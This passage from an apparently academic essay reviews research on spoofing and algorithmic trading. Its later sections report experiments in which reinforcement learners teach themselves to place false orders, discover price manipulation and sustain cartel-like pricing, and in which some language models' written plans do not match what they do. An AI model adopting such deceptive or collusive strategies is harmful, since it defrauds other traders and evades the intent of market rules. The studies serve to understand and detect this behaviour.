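Khorasanee (2024), in *Spoof, Bluff, Go For It*, defends spoofing and responds to the fear that legalising it would drive speculators away. He considers a bluff acceptable if it stays within market practices and does not betray a counterparty's trust or reliance on testimony. One could add that a false order is a real offer until the sender cancels it, so anyone fast enough can punish the bluff by accepting the offer. This defence is weaker when a program cancels the order whenever the market price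 approaches it. Hersch's argument against that kind of spoofing is stronger, though data are still needed to establish how much harm it does.

### Orders without names

Court records cover only the people whom the authorities decide to pursue. Market data cover far more, but the versions available to academics almost never identify the account behind an order, which makes it difficult or impossible to follow what a single algorithm does. A researcher might see an offer of 1,000 shares, a purchase of 100 shares, and then the offer's cancellation, without knowing whether one firm did all three.

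Researchers who work for regulators can see the identifiers, but MacKenzie reports that they still found untangling the algorithms' interactions, even over short periods, "computationally, and perhaps conceptually, close to intractable". His main example is the US Treasury market on 15 October 2014, when prices rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Five official bodies spent months studying those twelve minutes and said they could not fully identify what had driven the trading.

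The causes of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, twenty minutes of turmoil in US futures and shares, were still in dispute when MacKenzie wrote his manuscript in 2016. The Department of Justice alleged that for more than two hours that day, Sarao placed at least a fifth of all orders to sell futures on the S&P 500 share index. It also said he cancelled his main sell orders at about 1:40:12 p.m. Chicago time. MacKenzie points out that this was around a minute before the worst of the fall, and that cancelling sell orders should have made a plunge less likely, so there must have been other causes.

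*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, uses regulators' records to compare trading in these futures on the day of the crash with the three days before. A large automated selling program was running that day, and high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This supports MacKenzie's view that one cannot understand a program's effects by looking at that program alone, since these traders behaved much the same way in an ordinary market and in a crash. The comparison does not show how much Sarao's orders contributed.

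### What better records show

Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park did not face the problem of missing names in *Microstructure-based Manipulation* (2013), because their Korea Exchange records identified individual accounts. They counted an order as spoofing if it was at least twice the previous day's average size and at least six ticks (minimum price steps) from the market price, and if the trader then placed an order on the opposite side and withdrew the first one. Hersch reports that about 0.81% of all orders met this definition.

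The exchange's disclosure rule at the time let such distant orders create an impression of imbalance. The practice was profitable, and it fell drastically after the exchange changed the rule. This evidence strongly supports MacKenzie's claims that traders use false orders to exploit others' readings of the order book, and that outside rules affect how they do it. It supports his claim about algorithms less strongly, because the records date from the early 2000s and many of the traders on both sides were probably people.

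*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, measures speed races between trading firms using nine weeks of their messages to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary order-book data leave out, so the economists could see who lost each race as well as who won. They found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. Races most often lasted five to ten microseconds and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

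These figures confirm what MacKenzie's interviewees told him about makers and takers racing each other, and show that the races are routine. That is valuable because anyone following Goffman would want to know about ordinary events, and MacKenzie complains that regulators mostly study unusual ones. The messages cannot show whether any of the orders were false.

Fabre and Challet looked for false orders without knowing who sent them. They used data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and trained a small neural network on a million orders from December 2022 to predict how the price would move in the second after a new order arrived. They then imagined a trader who wants to sell $100 of bitcoin and considers placing a large false bid to push the price up:

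gain = expected cost without the false bid − expected cost with it

The second cost includes the risk that somebody accepts the false bid, leaving the trader with unwanted bitcoin to sell at a loss. If the gain is positive, spoofing with that bid would pay on average. They did the equivalent calculation for false offers.

Fabre and Challet applied the test to all 88.3 million bitcoin orders placed from 4 to 7 December 2024. About 8.6 million of these were large (worth at least $4,500), and the test flagged 31% of those as suspicious. The table compares the flagged orders with the other large orders, giving distances and price movements in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

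| Large orders | Average size | Average distance from the best price | Average price move after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | $25,291 | 7.45 | 0.15 |
| Normal | $15,980 | 4.06 | 0.05 |

The price movements, counted as positive when the price moved in the direction the order would push it, suggest that the network had learned something about how the market responds. This supports MacKenzie's claim that the order book helps to predict prices and that a false order could therefore move them. In a separate test, large orders near the best price had the most influence, which matches the assumption behind his interviewees' weighted averages. However, Fabre and Challet sampled only ten moments for each combination of size and distance.

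They also found almost no suspicious orders at the best price and took this as a sign that spoofers avoid it. But the test penalises orders that are likely to trade, so it would tend to miss spoofing at the best price even if it were common. It would probably have missed the "modify up" orders, whose sender may have found another way to avoid trading.

The 31% measures opportunity, and much of it may be honest trading. Market makers also place large orders away from the best price, and without identifiers, Fabre and Challet could not check whether the sender of a suspicious bid was selling at the same time. The Korean figure of 0.81% required a whole sequence of actions by one trader, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Neither figure confirms the remark that most new orders were fake, made by the Chicago trader, who may have been counting any order that its sender expected to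 cancel.

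## What studies of learning systems show

Most of the programs that MacKenzie's interviewees described followed fairly simple rules that a person had written. In the spoofing cases that reached court, a person had also planned the deception. A program that learns its own strategy might deceive others without being instructed to, and the programs it interacts with while learning could affect which strategy it learns.

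### Programs that find their own rules

In *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), Christian Borch, a sociologist at the University of Copenhagen, divides automated trading systems into two generations. First-generation systems follow strategies that people devise and code as rules. Second-generation systems use a model that people build to generate the strategy. Borch calls these newer systems "trading automatons" because they learn from markets and act partly on their own. The book is based on over a decade of fieldwork, with more than 200 interviews, according to the university's notice.

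An algorithm that sells whenever offers outnumber bids by three to one would belong to the first generation. Somebody chose that ratio and could explain why. In a second-generation system, people choose the data and the measure of success, but training determines how the program responds to an imbalance. The resulting program may be a neural network that contains no such rule. Borch and Min note in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* that people find the decisions of deep neural networks extremely hard to understand.

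MacKenzie accepts that a single algorithm can be seen as its firm's delegate, and Borch's title for the chapter on first-generation systems, "Human Action at a Distance", expresses much the same idea. Second-generation systems make this view harder to hold, even for a single algorithm, because nobody at the firm has decided what the algorithm will do, although the firm still decides to run it and keeps the profit.

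Borch, in *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading*, connects this to a familiar problem of delegation, in which someone acting for another person may have different goals or know things that person does not. ScienceNordic gives the example of Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses ruined Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson could earn large bonuses by speculating beyond his mandate. A program is not motivated by bonuses, but training that rewards only profit does not discourage it from making money in ways the firm would forbid.

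### Algorithms as a crowd

Borch relies on theories of crowds more than on Goffman to explain what happens when many algorithms interact. Crowd psychologists of the late nineteenth century argued that law-abiding people abandoned ordinary norms in a mob because leaders hypnotised them. Borch (2020), in *Crowd Behaviour in Financial Markets*, explains that later scholars rejected hypnosis as too simple. He keeps the idea of a "social avalanche", in which people give up some of their autonomy to the group. Borch argues that algorithms are subject to such avalanches too, although investors expected them to be immune because they have no emotions. He also argues that programs with individually rational strategies can together produce something like the flash crash of 2010.

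In *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people*, an article for The Conversation, Borch cites MacKenzie on how algorithms disguise themselves and adds that algorithms form expectations about each other's expectations. Programmers told Borch and his colleagues that their algorithms became unpredictable once they started interacting with other algorithms. Borch calls the result "collective machine behaviour" in a 2022 article, *Machine learning and social theory*.

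Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, give a more technical account, based on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. They argue that automated markets combine complex interactions with "tight coupling", which means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. (Goffman's "loose coupling" is a different idea, about how far society shapes an encounter.)

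Borch is most interested in moments when order breaks down, whereas the queuing and deception that MacKenzie describes happen all day. The crowd comparison explains less about the 2010 flash crash than it seems to. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern that day, so their programs did not change their behavior as a person in a riot does. The comparison would suit programs that keep learning from each other, since earlier encounters could change their later behavior.

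### A program that learned to spoof

An early experiment shows how a program could learn to deceive without being told to. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd simulated a market in which he could see who sent every order. The market had 500 agents that made bids and offers at random around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 that traded when the price differed from their own estimate, and ten that used order-book imbalance to predict the next price movement.

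Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed bids just below the best bid and waited for other agents to push up the price. It kept moving the bids so that they would not trade, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. From records of this program, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in any twenty consecutive actions. The network's only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buying or selling side. On new examples from the same simulation, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 sequences that were not spoofing.

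Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with one that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward). The learner estimates how good each action is in each situation:

value of an action = reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation

The number γ sets how much later rewards count. The reward was the profit or loss from selling shares, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. A false bid therefore costs a little and earns nothing directly. But if a price rise and a profitable sale usually follow, some of that profit counts towards the value of placing the bid. The learner can learn to spoof this way without any concept of a false order.

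One version of the learner could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It could not leave a bid waiting or cancel one, and it earned an average of $405 a day without spoofing. Byrd gave another version the full set of actions and no guidance. It learned to spoof and earned $23,644 a day with bids for 750 shares, $120,997 with 1,500 and $61,764 with 2,500.

Two further versions used the recogniser during training. In one, Byrd reduced the reward for a profitable sale when the learner's recent actions looked like spoofing:

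adjusted profit = profit × (1 − recogniser score)

With a score of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counted as $100. In the other version, the recogniser made the learner less likely to choose an action that, combined with its recent ones, would look like spoofing. The table compares both versions with the restricted learner and with the unguided learner that bid for 2,500 shares. The last column leaves out the book-reading agent with the fastest connection.

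| Learner | Average daily profit | Average recogniser score | Average daily loss of each slower book-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unguided | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Guided by adjusted profit | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Guided in choosing actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

The results support MacKenzie's explanation of why spoofing works. The agents that read the order book lost money to false bids, while the other two kinds of agent, which did not use the book to forecast prices, gained slightly on average. With bids for 1,500 shares, the averages imply that the ten book-reading agents together lost about $5 million a day. The learner received $121,000 of this, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders. A spoofer may therefore cause losses many times larger than its own profit.

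The guided learners are harder to assess. They earned about fifty times as much as the restricted learner, and the book-reading agents still lost far more to them than to the restricted learner. Byrd counts as spoofing only what the recogniser detects, so the guided learners' bids may still have misled others despite the low scores.

A law that defines spoofing by intent is hard to apply to a program that learns to spoof without guidance. Since recklessness is not enough to break the rule, Byrd suggests that an honest developer whose program learned to spoof might not have broken it. That defence would weaken once the developer had seen the program's orders. If profits rise 300-fold when a program is allowed to place and cancel bids, a firm has good reason to find out why. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require the use of recognisers in training, which would let them judge a firm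 by its precautions as well as its staff's intentions.

The experiment cannot show how often any of this happens in real markets. Byrd had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable, and gave the learner a short list of actions that included the ones needed for spoofing. The learner's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the book-reading agents' messages took at least 21 microseconds. Those agents also kept the same rules however much they lost. But MacKenzie's interviewees had already changed how their algorithms weighted suspicious orders, and a real firm losing half a million dollars a day would surely respond.

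### Manipulation with nobody to deceive

A newer experiment removes the other traders altogether. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, placed one learner in a market that consisted of equations for how trades affect prices. A purchase raises the price, and a sale lowers it, by:

lasting price change = θ × (size of trade)^δ

Here θ sets the strength of the effect. Because δ was 0.1, doubling the size of a purchase moves the price only about 7% further. Twenty small purchases raise the price almost fifteen times as much as one sale of the same total size lowers it. A trader can therefore profit by buying gradually and selling everything at once, though a separate cost, which grows with the size of each trade, limits the gain.

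The learner's only inputs were the time, the price and how many shares it held. It traded over 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested it 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility, the size of the random price movements. Its average profit was small but statistically significant at volatilities of 0.002 and 0.003. At 0.0168, the random movements were so large that its profit was indistinguishable from luck, as were the profits of strategies that the researchers calculated from the correct equations.

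The learner failed at the highest level, which was the most realistic of the three conditions because the researchers derived it from real data, the price of Microsoft shares in April 2018. Its success in the other two was also partly due to the design, because the reward at each step favoured buying. When the researchers reversed the reward's sign, the learner sold first instead.

Even so, the learner needed surprisingly little data. A competing method, which started with the correct form of the equations and estimated their parameters from 500 simulated large orders, lost money on average at all three levels. The experiment suggests that a program could find a weakness in a market before the program's owner knew about it. The experiment did not test deception, because the market contained no other algorithm that could misread a signal.

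### Markets of language models

Traders can now also use large language models, which read a description of the market and reply with an order. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used models in place of people to repeat a classic experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model. Every buyer had a private maximum price and every seller a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. If the market worked perfectly, six trades would take place at $2.00, though no trader knew this in advance.

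The traders saw the best bid, the best offer and the history of orders. The researchers repeated each five-round market ten times with each model. In the table, price spread measures how far trade prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The last column gives the share of possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of gains, round 5 |
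|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4 traders kept improving the best price by one cent and waited to trade until the bid and offer had almost met, so many rounds ended before they traded. Early orders also had a strong influence. After one side of a GPT-5.4 market posted its first order, the first trader on the other side almost always quoted its own limit, which left it no profit, though it could have started with a better price and revised it later.

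In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) argues that a market's rules matter more than how sophisticated its traders are. Her main evidence is a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, in which computer traders that bid at random, but never at a loss, did almost as well as people. These random traders did not hold out for slightly better prices. The language-model markets complicate her argument, since they all had the same rules but produced quite different results.

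### Whether anyone enforces a high price

Economists who study pricing algorithms worry that the algorithms may collude, keeping prices high and sharing a monopolist's profit. Struski and colleagues warn against inferring collusion from prices alone, because their traders sometimes missed the competitive price for other reasons. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, look instead for punishment, because a cartel lasts only if members who cut their prices lose by it when the others respond.

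Their test copies a running market, forces one program in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compares its rival's next move with what the rival does in the original. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will also charge 1.63. Even without collusion, a firm that cares only about its current profit would match roughly a third of the cut. With this test, researchers can see what a program would have done if another had acted differently, which MacKenzie's interviewees could not learn from the order book.

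Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different partners. Paired with copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignore the other firm. Against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, because the program would copy any cut and leave it worse off. Against a program that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

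Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. When the model had trained with the price-copying program, the pair earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but neither responded to a price cut by the other, so undercutting would have been profitable. When it had trained with the undercutting program, the pair earned 1.49 times the competitive profit but matched a 10% price cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable. Prices and profits alone would not have revealed this difference between the pairs.

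This second pattern is fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable. Among larger models without this training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so their written plans did not reliably predict their behaviour.

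The evidence for collusion in trading is weaker still. Tran and Yu also built a simplified trading game, in which language models without special training earned no more than the competitive profit and did not punish rivals. Q-learners in the same game held back their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but they did not respond when a rival traded more aggressively. Bad luck during training had made some aggressive orders look unprofitable, so they had stopped trying them.

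### Beyond trading

Borch suggests that research on trading algorithms could help people understand self-driving traffic and automated warfare. The most useful lesson for such systems is that a program's behaviour depends on which other programs are present when it learns and when it runs. The same small language model learned a different habit from each of three kinds of partner. Byrd's learner made its money from agents that read the order book. In a market without them it would probably have had little reason to spoof, and a developer who tested it there could have concluded that it would not spoof elsewhere.

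Deception is also likely wherever many programs act on a shared signal that is easy to fake. If self-driving cars chose routes from common reports of congestion, someone could clear a road for themselves by falsely reporting a traffic jam. A test with one car would not reveal the problem, because the benefit comes from diverting other cars. MacKenzie's interviewees gave more weight to orders near the best price, where faking is riskier, and designers of other systems could also rely more on signals that are harder or riskier to fake.

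*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Spoofing is a form of conflict, and enforced high prices are a form of collusion. Miscoordination, in which programs with the same goal fail to work together, hardly appears in research on trading, because traders want different prices. The stalled GPT-5.4 markets are the closest example, since buyers and sellers both lost by failing to trade. Studies of trading are therefore a poor guide to programs that share a goal, for example a team that one company has assigned to the same job.

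Trading is also unusually simple and orderly, because an algorithm can do little except enter, change or cancel an order, and profit is a clear measure of how well it has done. Language models that negotiate in words have far more ways to mislead each other and to make promises. When Tran and Yu let the traders in their game send one message per period, one model proposed acting together in about four-fifths of its messages but still did not punish rivals.

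The swarm comparison that MacKenzie treats with caution may suit traffic better than trading, because a self-driving car responds mainly to the vehicles near it, while most trading algorithms see the same order book. An exchange's matching engine decides who is first in the queue, whatever the algorithms do. But Aldridge points out that programs that shop on people's behalf have shared standards only for payment and identity, not for deciding who gets something scarce. If two of them want the last seat on a flight, the first to arrive may not get it, and MacKenzie's findings about queues would then do little to help predict what they do.
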